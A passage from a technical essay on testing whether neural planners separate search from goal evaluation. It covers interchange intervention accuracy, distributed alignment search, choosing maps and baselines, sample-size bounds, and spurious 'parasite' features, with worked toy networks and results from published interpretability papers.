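The simplest response is to permit only linear maps. Besides the networks trained to order, Sun and Toneva provide some support for this. They hand-coded six transformers to check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by counting. They made 100 variants of each and measured how well a linear map could convert one network's activations into another's. Variants of the same program were close to each other. On a scale from 0 to 1, the different sorting programs had an average similarity of 0.43 with each other and 0.01 with the counting programs. So linear relations can preserve a good deal about the algorithm, at least in hand-built networks.

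Permitting only linear maps can miss variables that a network stores in some other way. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks stored each symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a magnitude, so the same symbol in two positions lay on a single line. If a planner stored the steps of its plan like this, a linear map couldn't copy one occurrence of a move without disturbing the other, and a low score would reflect the map's limits more than the planner's structure. Geiger, Harding and Icard add that they know of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that has been found to be stored nonlinearly. This is reassuring, but researchers have mostly used linear tools to look.

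Another response is to test the map on new kinds of input. In Sutter and colleagues' main language-model experiments, the test sentences were new, but the names also appeared in the map's training data. When they used separate sets of names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, nonlinear maps still scored 100% and linear maps did reasonably well. This is probably the best of the three checks, because a map that works as a lookup table would fail on names that weren't in its training data.

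Testing a map on held-out inputs is not always possible. The two-colour planner has only four inputs, so leaving one out removes a quarter of its behaviour. Researchers also have to decide which inputs count as new. If a map fitted to red and blue fails on green, the map may have memorised its examples, or the planner may be unable to handle green. Checking whether the planner works on green without intervention helps to distinguish these explanations.

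The remaining option is to allow complex maps but penalise their complexity. Researchers met the same problem with probes, which can also score well by memorising. Sutter and colleagues list several proposals from that debate, such as plotting accuracy against complexity, or measuring how many bits it takes to describe the probe together with its errors. None of these settled the matter, because there is no agreed way to weigh accuracy against complexity. In the planner that stores g and the match, moving from linear to nonlinear maps raises the score from 75% to 100% by adding one conditional sign flip, but these figures don't determine whether the gain justifies the added complexity.

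Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. They lean towards linear maps for the language-model task because the linear score followed the model's own performance most closely, but they admit they can't justify this formally.

### Which bases training favours

The case for rotations would be stronger if networks tended to put independent quantities in perpendicular directions without being explicitly trained to. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They trained transformers to predict the next token in sequences generated by five hidden processes running side by side. At each step, three of the processes chose one of three symbols and the other two chose one of four. Each of the 432 possible combinations had its own token, and nothing in the token revealed that it stood for five separate choices. A start token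 brought the vocabulary to 433.

To predict well, a network has to track the state of each of the five processes. Each state has three entries that add up to a fixed total, so it can vary in only two dimensions. A network therefore needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions to track the processes separately, and 3⁵ − 1 = 242 to track every combination of their states jointly.

The number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the activations fell from about 100 at the start of training to 11 by the end. The main network was only 120 dimensions wide, too narrow for a 242-dimensional representation, so this result alone can't show that training favors the smaller one. But networks 480 dimensions wide, which had room for either, also learned the smaller representation.

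Shai and colleagues located the subspace that stored each of the five processes by varying that process and holding the other four fixed. If the five subspaces were exactly perpendicular, their dimensions would add up to the dimension of the space they span together. The sum was 14 and the joint dimension was 12, so the subspaces were nearly perpendicular. The overlap between every pair also fell sharply during training, but only in the two main directions for each process, where the theory places the information.

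They then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer who can't tell which tokens are random has linked beliefs about the five processes, so tracking the processes separately loses information. The networks still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, whatever the noise level. When the noise was high, they later spread into more dimensions, which improved their predictions. The early stage is the best evidence that the networks are biased towards separate storage, because storing the processes separately made their predictions less accurate at that point.

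For a planner, these results make rotations a reasonable first guess. The route's colour and the wanted colour can vary independently, much like two of the hidden processes. Storing them separately takes two dimensions, while storing them jointly adds a third, s × g, which is positive when the colours match. The planner has to compute that match to decide, so a clean separation is more likely before evaluation than after it.

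This evidence comes from small networks that predicted synthetic data rather than choosing actions, so it may not carry over to real planners. Recurrent networks, which include many of the planners researchers have studied, followed the pattern only partly, and the pattern was less clear in wider networks. Shai and colleagues measured the shape of the activations rather than copying parts of them between runs. Perpendicular storage makes it easier to change s without changing g, but it doesn't guarantee that the rest of the network will use the new value of s properly.

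### Settling the choice before the test

Researchers should fix the class of maps, the causal model, the layer and the number of dimensions that a copy may replace before they see any scores. The number of dimensions matters because nonlinear maps scored higher in Sutter and colleagues' experiments when they could replace more of the layer. Rotations are a sensible main choice for a planner. The held-out test inputs should include something absent from the map's training data, such as new maze layouts or new pairings of route and goal.

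Researchers should then run the same test on the other rungs and report all the scores. A planner that passes with single neurons gives stronger evidence of separability than one that needs a rotation, and one that passes only with a deep nonlinear map gives very little. It is also worth finding out what the more flexible map adds when the score jumps between two neighbouring rungs, as it does for the planner that stores g and the match.

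Researchers should fit the same classes of map, with the same amount of data, to an untrained copy of the network, and report the trained network's accuracy without interventions. Sutter and colleagues found that even linear maps sometimes reached a higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task. If rotations reach 95% IIA on the trained planner and stay near 50% on the untrained one, training has probably produced the separation. If a deep nonlinear map reaches 95% on both, the score is no evidence that either network separates search from evaluation.

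## Running interchange interventions and scoring them

With the causal model, the layer and the class of maps settled, a researcher can run the test itself. One interchange intervention takes four steps:

1. Choose two inputs, the base and the source.
2. Run the network on the source and record the value of the part that the map assigns to the variable.
3. Run the network on the base, overwrite the same part with the recorded value, and let the remaining layers finish.
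4. Make the same swap in the causal model and compare the two outputs.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a pair of sums with "17+25=" as the base and "30+47=" as the source. Suppose the variable is the carry, which is 1 in the base and 0 in the source. Adding 17 and 25 with a carry of 0 gives 32 instead of 42, so the swap succeeds only if the language model also answers 32.

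As a formula, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is:

IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[network(base, part ← source's value) = model(base, variable ← source's value)]

The sum runs over N pairs of base and source, and 1[…] is 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. *MIB* takes its pairs from a fixed dataset, while *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives every combination of inputs equal weight. The two conventions can produce very different scores for the same network.

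Researchers copy values from real runs because most of the values one could write into a network never occur on any input, as Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RAVEL*. But this means interchange tests check less, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats passing all of them as a weaker property than constructive abstraction.

### Distributed alignment search

We could find the right rotation by hand for network 1, which stores s + g and s − g, but for larger layers we need to search for it. Even without rotations, there are about 600 million ways to pick 16 neurons out of 32, and Geiger and colleagues estimate that testing them all would take 600 million seconds, or 19 years. Their alternative, distributed alignment search (DAS), took 502 seconds.

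DAS starts with some rotation R and chooses how many of the rotated coordinates, k, stand for the variable. For each training pair, it rotates the base's and the source's activations, replaces the base's first k coordinates with the source's, and rotates back:

new activations = R⁻¹(source's first k coordinates, base's remaining coordinates)

The rest of the network then runs on the new activations. DAS measures how far the output is from the causal model's prediction and adjusts R slightly to reduce the error. It uses gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, but updates only R and keeps the network's weights frozen. With two variables, each gets its own block of coordinates.

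Gradient descent can't optimize IIA directly, because a small turn of the axes usually leaves every output the same. In network 1, take a base with a blue route and a red goal, and a source with a red route and a blue goal. After a goal swap the network should take the route, which it does when its second neuron is 0. If the swapped axis is off by an angle α, that neuron ends up at 2 sin 2α, which is 2 at 45 degrees (where the axis is a single neuron), 1.29 at 20 degrees and 0.68 at 10 degrees. All three are failures under IIA, but a loss that grows with the neuron's distance from 0 falls steadily as the axis approaches the correct direction.

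On the hierarchical equality task from the previous section, DAS reached 100% IIA in the first hidden layer. The best group of neurons that Geiger and colleagues found without rotating scored 60%, and the set of neurons closest to the learned rotation scored 73%.

The researcher must still choose the layer and usually k, although the version of DAS in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns k as well. The training pairs also matter. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) trained a similar map to carry the position of the right answer in multiple-choice questions. Shuffling the source-base pairings lowered IIA by only 0.07 points. Drawing the sources from the base prompts themselves, a narrower pool, lowered it by another 5.63 points. For a planner, a wide range of mazes probably matters more than carefully matched pairs.

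A part that passes as one variable may hold two. Geiger and colleagues used a rotation to find a part of BERT, a language model, that scored 100% as a record of whether one word entails another (as "dog" entails "mammal"). They then kept that rotation fixed and trained a second one inside the part. The second rotation could swap the identity of a single word with up to 98% accuracy, so the part stored the two words separately. The same check on hierarchical equality stayed near 50%. In a planner, if some part passes as the match m, looking inside it for s and g helps distinguish the fused model from the factored one.

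### Three swaps

A goal-specific planner can respond to a new goal by searching again, so the test has to combine a search result from one run with a goal from another. There are three ways to do this.

A goal swap takes g from the source and keeps the base's s. A search swap takes s from the source and keeps the base's g. A double swap takes g from one source, s from another, and the rest of the layer from the base.

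In a deep or recurrent network, the goal may enter before the search has finished, and the search will then respond to the new goal. To keep the base's s, the researcher can record it in an unmodified run of the base and write it back in after the search. Running the goal swap with and without this step shows how much of the planner's response depends on searching again.

*RAVEL* contains the published test most similar to these. It looks for the part of a language model that stores one attribute of an entity, such as a city's continent, and copies that part from a prompt about Tokyo into prompts about Paris. If that part stores only the continent, "Paris is in the continent of" should now continue with "Asia", while "People in Paris speak" should still continue with "French". The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as intended, and the Iso score is the share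 that leave the other attributes unchanged.

A planner is harder to test because we can't ask it a separate question to measure s. Its one decision depends on both s and g, so the only way to tell whether a goal swap left s unchanged is to check whether the decision is right for the new goal.

Huang and colleagues average Cause and Iso into a single score. A part that does nothing would get about 0% for Cause and 100% for Iso, averaging about 50%, which is a good reason to keep the two scores separate. The scores for the three swaps are also better kept separate, and the swaps are a way of laying out results, not a published index.

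### Network 2

Network 2 solves the two-colour task by storing its search result, s, in a different neuron for each goal. Here red is coded as 0 and blue as 1. The layer has three neurons: a equals s when red is wanted and 0 otherwise, c equals s when blue is wanted and 0 otherwise, and the third holds g. The output is 1 − a when g = 0 and c when g = 1.

| Route | Goal | a | c | g | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
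| red | red | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (takes it) |
| blue | red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (refuses) |
| red | blue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 (refuses) |
| blue | blue | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 (takes it) |

The network gives the correct output for every input. Linear probes would also decode both variables perfectly, since a + c always equals s and the third neuron always equals g.

Swapping g exposes the problem. Suppose the base has a blue route and a red goal, so the layer holds (1, 0, 0), and we copy in a blue goal. The layer becomes (1, 0, 1). The output now depends on c, which is still 0, so the network rejects a blue route even though the goal is blue. On a red route both slots hold 0, so reading the wrong one doesn't change the output.

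When the two runs have the same goal, the swap changes nothing and the prediction is correct. When the goals differ, the prediction is correct for red routes and wrong for blue ones. The prediction is therefore correct for 12 of the 16 pairs (75%), and for 4 of the 8 pairs in which the goal changes (50%).

In the table below, the first figure in each cell weights all combinations of inputs equally. The figure in brackets covers only cases where the run that supplies s and the run that supplies g have different goals. The "spare goal" planner is network 1 with a second copy of g on an extra neuron. It compares s with that copy, but the researcher has mapped g to the original.

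| Planner | Goal swap | Search swap | Double swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1, rotated axes | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| Network 1 with a spare goal | 50% (0%) | 100% (100%) | 50% (50%) |
| Network 2, its own neurons | 75% (50%) | 75% (50%) | 75% (50%) |
| Network 2, result moved with the goal | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |

The pattern of swap results helps to locate the fault. For the spare-goal planner, the search swap works and the goal swap has no effect, so the researcher has found s but not the g that the output uses. For network 2, all three swaps fail equally often because the layer contains only the search slots and the goal, so every test produces the same mixtures.

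The last row uses a nonlinear map. It reads g and treats the search result in that goal's slot as s. After a goal swap, it writes s into the new goal's slot and clears the old one. Adding a fixed amount to c whenever the goal turns blue would not work, because c must end at 0 for a red route and at 1 for a blue one.

The map does some of the network's work. In an ordinary run, the earlier layers put the result in the slot that matches the goal, and here the map does that instead. It doesn't trace the route or compare the colours; the output still makes that comparison. The nonlinear map in the previous section, for the planner that stores g and the match, did more because it computed the comparison itself.

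The 100% score shows that the result of a search for red can be used for a search for blue if it is moved, and the 50% score shows that the network doesn't move it. If an engineer changes only g at this layer, the planner will fail on blue routes, but it will work if the engineer also moves the result. Both scores belong in the report, along with a description of what the map does.

A rule as short as "move the result to the other slot" is also easy to check. In a larger network of this type, the rule should work for search results that were not in the map's training data, whereas the lookup-table maps that Sutter and colleagues describe would need a new entry for each. The question of whether a map is a rule or a lookup table is likely to come up often, since *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods are substantially better at locating causal variables.

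### Which pairs, and compared with what

According to *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), the theory of causal abstraction doesn't specify which interventions to evaluate. The choice of interventions can produce almost any score. If a share q of the pairs changes the goal, and a share r of those have a blue base route, network 2's goal-swap score is 1 − qr. When every pair changes the goal, the score is 100% if all the base routes are red and 0% if they are all blue.

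The effect is just as large in trained networks. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The test swapped each kept unit with a fixed probability. The networks agreed on 99% of tests when that probability was 10%, and on 69% when it was 50%.

Interpreting a score also requires a baseline. In the two-colour task, a swap that has no effect scores 50% over all pairs and 0% over pairs with different goals, as copying h1 did in network 1. Random guessing scores 50% on both. Network 2's 50% on pairs with different goals is therefore no better than guessing, although its errors aren't random.

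The baselines change when there are more possible answers. Muratore and Mathis list results for the carry in two-digit addition in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. A random subspace scored 26%. Copying the layer's entire activation vector and using DAS each scored 35% at their best layers, so the DAS rotation gave no improvement over copying the whole vector.

The baseline can also depend on the size of the network. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that took 16 numbers as input. Accuracy stayed at 50% on small networks but rose above that when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input, because a wide enough random layer contains some directions that happen to work. This is another reason to test an untrained copy of the planner. Its score should be reported with two more baselines from the same pairs, one with no swap and one that swaps a random subspace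 of the same size.

### What an average hides

Network 2 and the goal-specific planner from earlier both have goal-swap scores of 75% and 50%. The goal-specific planner's only error is refusing routes it should take. Network 2 does this too, but it also takes blue routes when the goal is red. If taking a wrong route is worse than missing a right one, the two planners are not equally good, even though their average scores are the same.

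*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding such patterns. They link two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted output, then look for groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. In one experiment, Gemma 2 2B read ten statements about who filled what with which drink and answered a question about one of them. They tested the hypothesis that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of all pairs were linked, but the hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last, where IIA was 90%, and poorly for the six in between.

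In network 2, the method links any two inputs with the same goal. The only inputs it links across goals are the two red routes. The groups therefore mostly follow the goal, which is a strong hint that the network stores its results differently for each goal.

A high score within a group doesn't always show that the tested part stores the variable. Li and colleagues tested a subspace that was meant to store the language of a city. Its overall IIA was only 14.3%, but it reached about 98% in groups made up almost entirely of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change anything, so a part that did nothing would also score high. For a planner, the equivalent is a high score on swaps between runs with the same goal.

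Researchers should report the result for the worst group of swaps alongside the average. A goal swap in the two-colour planner has only eight combinations to list, since there are two route colours, two old goals and two new goals. For a maze planner, a researcher could group the swaps by old and new goal, by distance to the goal, and by whether the new goal requires a different first move.

### Accuracy or divergence

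IIA does not measure how confident the network is. If the causal model predicts that the planner takes the route, output probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 for taking it both count as successes, while 0.49 counts as a failure. A divergence measures how far the network's probabilities are from a target distribution. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the target and q is the network's output. If the target gives taking the route a probability of 1, the KL divergence is 0.01 for an output of 0.99, 0.67 for 0.51 and 0.71 for 0.49.

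A causal model that outputs only "take it" is a poor target, because it penalises a planner for uncertainty it also has without any swap. Muratore and Mathis instead use the network's own probabilities on the source as the target. They tested this on school science questions with four options, training one map on the model's full probabilities, one on its top answer, and one on the correct answer. In the 111 test pairs where the model had got the source question wrong, it gave that same wrong answer after the swap 85.9% of the time with the full-probability map, 79.3% with the top-answer map and 72.1% with the correct-answer map.

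The maps ranked differently on the two kinds of score. Over all 589 test pairs, the full-probability map had the lowest average divergence, at 0.020, followed by the correct-answer map at 0.090 and the top-answer map at 0.117. On the benchmark's own score, which counts only correct answers, the correct-answer map scored slightly higher than the full-probability map, 71.45% to 70.03%.

Wrong answers are informative about separability. If a planner misclassifies a dark blue square as red, a search swap should carry that error over to the new run. A test that scores against the true colour would count this as a failed swap, even though the error came from the search.

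Asiaee found that the choice of measure hardly mattered when the swaps were mild. But when each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, accuracy gave 67.4% and a divergence-based score gave 57.8%, a gap too large to be sampling error. IIA is easier to interpret and the better headline figure. The divergence is worth reporting alongside it, especially when IIA is too close to 100% to distinguish one map from another.

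### How many swaps are enough

The two-colour planner has 16 pairs, so a researcher can test them all. A maze planner has far too many, and the IIA from a sample is only an estimate. If the researcher fixes the number of swaps in advance and draws them independently, Asiaee's simplest bound, which uses Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number needed:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the margin of error and δ is the accepted risk that the true score lies outside it. At 95% confidence, a margin of 10 points takes 185 swaps, 5 points takes 738, and 1 point takes 18,445.

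Small samples can be enough to show a clear failure. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) trained swaps of the carry digit in two versions of a language model and tested each on 64 new pairs. The swaps succeeded in 1.6% of cases in one version and 12.5% in the other. Even with the 17-point margin of error for 64 pairs, these rates rule out a swap that works reliably.

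The margin is wider for any subgroup. If a researcher draws 738 of network 2's pairs at random, only about 185 will combine a blue base route with a change of goal. The overall score then has a margin of 5 points, but the score for those 185 pairs, which are the cases that fail, has a margin of 10. It makes sense to decide which subgroups matter before drawing the swaps, and to draw enough for each.

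This bound isn't valid if the researcher watches the score and stops when it looks good. Asiaee's remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remains valid at every stopping point. The simplest version spreads the 5% risk of error over all possible sample sizes, which widens the intervals. After 5,000 swaps, the margin is 4.6 points, compared with 1.9 for a sample size fixed in advance.

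A more sophisticated version uses a series of bets. For each candidate value of the true score, a gambler starts with one coin and bets on every swap at odds that would be fair if the candidate were correct. If the candidate is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 coins, so the researcher can discard any candidate for which the gambler reaches 20. The interval of remaining candidates shrinks quickly when nearly all swaps have the same outcome. For the digit network that agreed on 99% of tests, betting took 64 swaps to establish a score of at least 90%, while the simpler sequence took 1,141.

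Researchers may also want to aim their swaps at likely failures. This biases the average unless they give those swaps less weight, and Asiaee shows how to do so while keeping the bound valid. But a sampler that learned from earlier failures needed more swaps than plain random sampling. It needed a median of 118 to show that a poor abstraction scored below 70%, compared with 88 for random sampling, and 3,800 to show that a better one scored at least 90%, compared with 1,217.

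A researcher who tests many places and reports the best one needs stricter bounds. Three kinds of swap at ten layers give 30 scores, and dividing the 5% risk among them raises the number of swaps needed for a 5-point margin from 738 to 1,419 per score. The researcher also has to draw these swaps after training the map, from inputs not used in the training. The bound applies only to the population the inputs came from. For example, 18,445 swaps among the same 20 mazes estimate the score for those mazes to within one point, but they don't provide a margin for a new maze.

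## Checking that a high score is not spurious

A researcher can measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) to within a point by running enough swaps, but the score can still come from a mechanism the network never uses. Allowing only linear maps rules out the lookup tables that unrestricted maps can build, but not a map joining two directions that are unrelated in ordinary runs.

### Parasite features

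In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues imagine an English language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, so "the key" takes "is" and "the keys" takes "are". They add a neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The rest of the network doesn't use this neuron, so the model's behavior doesn't change.

The model also has a direction that controls the verb's number. Suppose values above 0 produce "are", values below 0 produce "is", and every singular subject sets the direction to −1. A linear map can treat the gender neuron and the number direction as a single variable. If we copy that variable from a sentence about a woman into "The man next to the counter", the gender neuron rises by 2. The map can add the same amount to the number direction, raising it from −1 to +1, so the model continues with "are". The subject's gender now seems to determine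 the verb's number, although neither English nor the model has such a rule.

This is a parasite feature. It combines a discriminative direction, which sorts the inputs into two groups, with a steering direction, which changes the output when something pushes the activations along it. If the map reads along r and writes along w, the copy is:

new activations = base + [r · (source − base)] w

A general linear map can use different directions for r and w and make the push as large as necessary. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable map exists if the two groups are far enough apart relative to the spread within each, and if ordinary activations stay away from the point where the output flips. The directions r and w can be perpendicular and concern unrelated things.

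A rotation must read and write along the same direction, so it can't amplify the difference in the gender neuron's values. At 45 degrees it passes on half the difference, which would move the number direction only from −1 to 0. But if the gender neuron took the values −3 and +3, half the difference would be 3, enough to flip the verb. Rotations are therefore safer than general linear maps, but they can still find parasites.

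### Verbs and sums

Sutter and colleagues then looked for parasites in real models, without adding any neurons. They applied a rotation, then a linear map to two of the rotated coordinates, and copied one of those two. This is only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone.

For the gender rule, they trained maps in Pythia 1B on 400 sentence pairs and tested them on 50 new pairs. All the subjects were singular. Since the model doesn't follow the rule on its own, they measured how far each swap shifted the odds between singular and plural verbs. The more flexible map had strong effects across layers, and the plain rotation had weaker ones.

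The gap between the maps varied by model. Scores are on a logarithmic scale, where each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In Qwen2 1.5B, the flexible map scored 2.83 at its best layer, and the rotation scored 2.03 at its best. In GPT-2 Medium, the flexible map's best score was 2.46 and the rotation's was 2.53, so the extra flexibility didn't help, possibly because the rotation had already found a parasite without it.

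The carry digit in addition is a plausible explanation, unlike the gender rule. Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of two-digit sums right. Copying in a carry of 0 should lower the answer by 10, as in the earlier example of 17 + 25. With 34,400 training pairs and 1,000 test items, the flexible map reliably did this at its best layer, but rotations did not.

Further checks suggest that this map had selected a parasite. Sutter and colleagues moved activations around the selected plane and recorded the answers. Sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. In a comparison case of genuine subject-verb agreement, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their own outputs.

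Removing the plane altogether lowered accuracy on ordinary sums only slightly, from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing random planes left it at about 99.1%. This is good evidence that the model doesn't need the plane, though other components may have compensated for its loss.

The most persuasive check was to train the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by an amount other than 10. This worked at least 96.6% of the time for every amount from 1 to 9. No sensible method of addition has a carry that changes the answer by 7, so success at changing it by 10 is weak evidence that the model uses this direction as its carry. The model may still store a real carry elsewhere, perhaps nonlinearly.

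A parasite can still score well on new test examples. In another experiment, the map made the topic of a review (food or entertainment) control whether Llama labelled its sentiment positive or negative. None of the test nouns or adjectives appeared in the training data, but swaps between topics still made the target label 37 times more probable relative to the other. The parasite generalised because the model had a general direction for the topic.

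### A parasite in a planner

These experiments all used language models, so applying their results to planners is an inference. In a planner, a direction that only varies with the goal, combined with one that pushes the output towards a move, would look like a goal variable that can be edited.

The planner that stores g on one neuron and the match on another shows how this could happen. Its best linear map for copying g also adds any change in g to the match neuron, and that neuron alone determines whether the planner takes the route.

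Suppose a researcher tests this map only on blue routes. When the goal is red, both neurons are at −1. Copying in a blue goal raises both to +1, and the planner correctly takes the route. Every swap succeeds, so the score is 100%.

When the route and the goal are both red, the match neuron starts at +1. Copying in a blue goal should make the planner reject the route, but the map raises the match neuron to +3 and the planner accepts it. Every swap that changes the goal fails on red routes. The map has no usable goal variable and only shifts the match neuron in a direction that happens to be correct for blue routes.

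A maze planner could produce the same false result if the coin were to the agent's right and the key to its left in most test mazes. Pushing the agent to the right whenever the goal changed from key to coin would then score well, but an engineer who used this method for retargeting would get an agent that turns right no matter where the coin is.

### The dispute over dormant directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda had already described a closely related problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Their simplest example is a network that takes a number x and returns it. Its three hidden neurons hold x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron is causally disconnected, because the output does not depend on it. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 in ordinary runs but setting it to another value would change the output.

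If we copy the component along the diagonal between those two neurons from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, the hidden values become 3, 2 and 1. The output is 5, as if we had copied x itself. But the third neuron, which normally carries x to the output, still holds 1.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the earlier task of naming the person who receives something. They searched one layer for a direction recording whether that person's name came first, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. Swapping along the best direction removed 46.7%, but the figure fell to 13.5% when they took out the part of the direction that doesn't affect later computation. Swapping the entire layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. For a direction in the residual stream, the running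 total that each layer adds to, the same check lowered the figure only from 140.7% to 127.5%, so they accepted that direction as genuine.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Inputs make activations vary along many directions, and a real variable can lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. It may therefore fail the test that removes the disconnected part.

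Wu and colleagues' own example doesn't quite work. They applied the test to the third neuron of the toy network, which clearly carries the number, and the swap gave 1.8 instead of 5. But they had left the remaining direction shorter than unit length. Rescaling it to unit length, as the usual swap formula requires, brings the output back to 5. They say that rescaling would make the loss larger, which is incorrect here. However, the diagonal direction also gives 5 after rescaling, so the test can't distinguish the real pathway from the spurious one in this network.

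Network 1, which stores s + g and s − g, supports their general point better. Its output depends only on the second neuron, so the first is disconnected. Removing the disconnected part of the goal axis leaves only the second neuron, and the score falls from 100% to 50%. Yet copying along the full axis puts the layer in exactly the state that changing the instruction would produce. The second neuron also isn't dormant, since it changes whenever the goal does.

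Wu and colleagues also questioned the GPT-2 evidence. The swap that removed 46.7% of the preference changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A model can lose about half its preference and still give the same answer, for example when its probability for the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so three components with an effect of this size could together change the answer. Both points are reasonable, and they are good reasons to report both how much of the preference is removed and how often the answer changes.

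Wu and colleagues' reply to Makelov and colleagues is most convincing about training data. Makelov and colleagues also fitted directions to single pairs of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks. A direction fitted this way may only implement "return the source's answer", a description that fits any network that gives an answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

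*Parasite Features* changes the argument because neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant. The model may use the discriminative direction for another task and the steering direction all the time, as it does with verb number. Looking for unused directions will therefore miss some parasites. The paper also links unrelated concepts, which makes the result harder to defend as a fact about geometry. A successful swap doesn't show that the network connects the two directions, although Wu and colleagues are right that using an ignored direction isn't a fault in itself.

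### Testing what the causal model leaves out

A causal model of a planner also implies that anything it omits doesn't affect the decision. If s and g are the only variables that matter, we should be able to hold them fixed and change the rest of the layer without changing the decision.

The planner with a spare goal fails this test. It compares s with a second copy of g, in a neuron the researcher hasn't mapped. If we keep s and the mapped g from the base but take that neuron's value from a run with a different goal, the decision is wrong in all eight pairs.

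The benchmark by Méloux and colleagues shows why this test matters. Its ten systems include a gas of 128 simulated particles, a gene network, a small transformer that ranks numbers, and the MOS 6502 processor. Its deliberately broken explanations include a ranking rule that runs backwards and a processor with one bit stuck at 0. On an error scale from 0 to 1, a good measure should give a correct explanation at most 0.10 and a broken one at least 0.15. Measures based on information alone did poorly.

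Méloux and colleagues propose the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). In the notation used earlier for abstraction, it is:

CAE = average of D[model(x′, ω(i)), τ(network(x, i))]

D is the distance between the two results, and the average is over inputs x and interventions i. Some interventions set several variables at once, and some give random values to unmapped parts of the network. Under the causal model, changing an unmapped part alone should have no effect, so any effect adds to the error. Researchers can choose interventions on the causal model and find matching network states, or choose interventions on the network and translate them into interventions on the causal model.

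Six purpose-built cases show what the different causal measures miss. In each, the flawed explanation either matches ordinary behaviour or fails only under particular interventions.

| Fault in the explanation | IIA | CAE without unmapped parts | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a resource that affects the output | missed | missed | caught |
| Omits a backup path | missed | missed | caught |
| Gives an intermediate variable the wrong value | missed | caught | caught |
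| Claims an effect that doesn't exist | caught | caught | caught |
| Has the wrong rule for a state no input produces | caught | caught | caught |
| Omits a real effect of an intermediate variable | missed | caught | caught |

The backup path turns the output on only when two unmapped switches differ, so a test that never changes those switches can't reveal it. A planner with such a path could pass every goal swap and then fail when an engineer's edit changed only one switch.

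In the case with the wrong intermediate value, the system computes m = 2x and then outputs m + 3. In the explanation, m = 3x and the output is ⅔m + 3, so both give 2x + 3. If we copy m from a run with x = 3, the system receives 6, the explanation receives 9, and both output 9, so the error does not lower IIA. Setting m to 6 in both exposes the error, because the system outputs 9 and the explanation outputs 7.

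Two of the IIA results are odd. Copying values from real runs cannot produce a state no input reaches, so ordinary IIA should miss that fault. Ordinary IIA should catch the omitted effect, because copying the intermediate variable changes the system's output but not the explanation's. The benchmark's version of IIA may work differently from the swaps described earlier, so these two results may not apply to those swaps.

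Other causal measures failed for more practical reasons. Two of them alter the explanation's own parameters, and they produced no score on most systems. Another tries every combination of inputs, so it works only when the inputs have finitely many possible values.

Most of the ten systems have no unmapped parts, so the evidence for testing such parts is narrower than the number of systems suggests. The paper lists the gene network and a logic circuit as exceptions, but elsewhere describes the circuit as having no unmapped parts. The evidence therefore comes mainly from the hidden resource and the backup path, though both results are clear.

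Setting unmapped parts to random values can also be too disruptive. In the example with a state that no input produces, this sometimes raised the error of the correct explanation, which made the broken one harder to recognise. In a neural network, random activations could disrupt planning even if the causal model were right. A gentler approach is to start by copying unmapped parts from other real runs, then change them independently to look for backup paths. Finding rare faults takes many trials. If a backup path matters in one swap in a hundred, it takes 299 random swaps to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

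CAE also takes the map as given. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a complicated enough map could pass, so the other checks are still needed even when the error is low.

### A checklist for planners

A sensible order starts with the map, then moves to the inputs and the rest of the network:

1. **Fit the map to an untrained copy of the planner.** This detects a map that has learned the task itself. Makelov and colleagues cite a precedent in computer vision, where a popular class of methods for highlighting important pixels was insensitive to whether the network had been trained. A parasite can pass this check, because its two directions may appear only during training.

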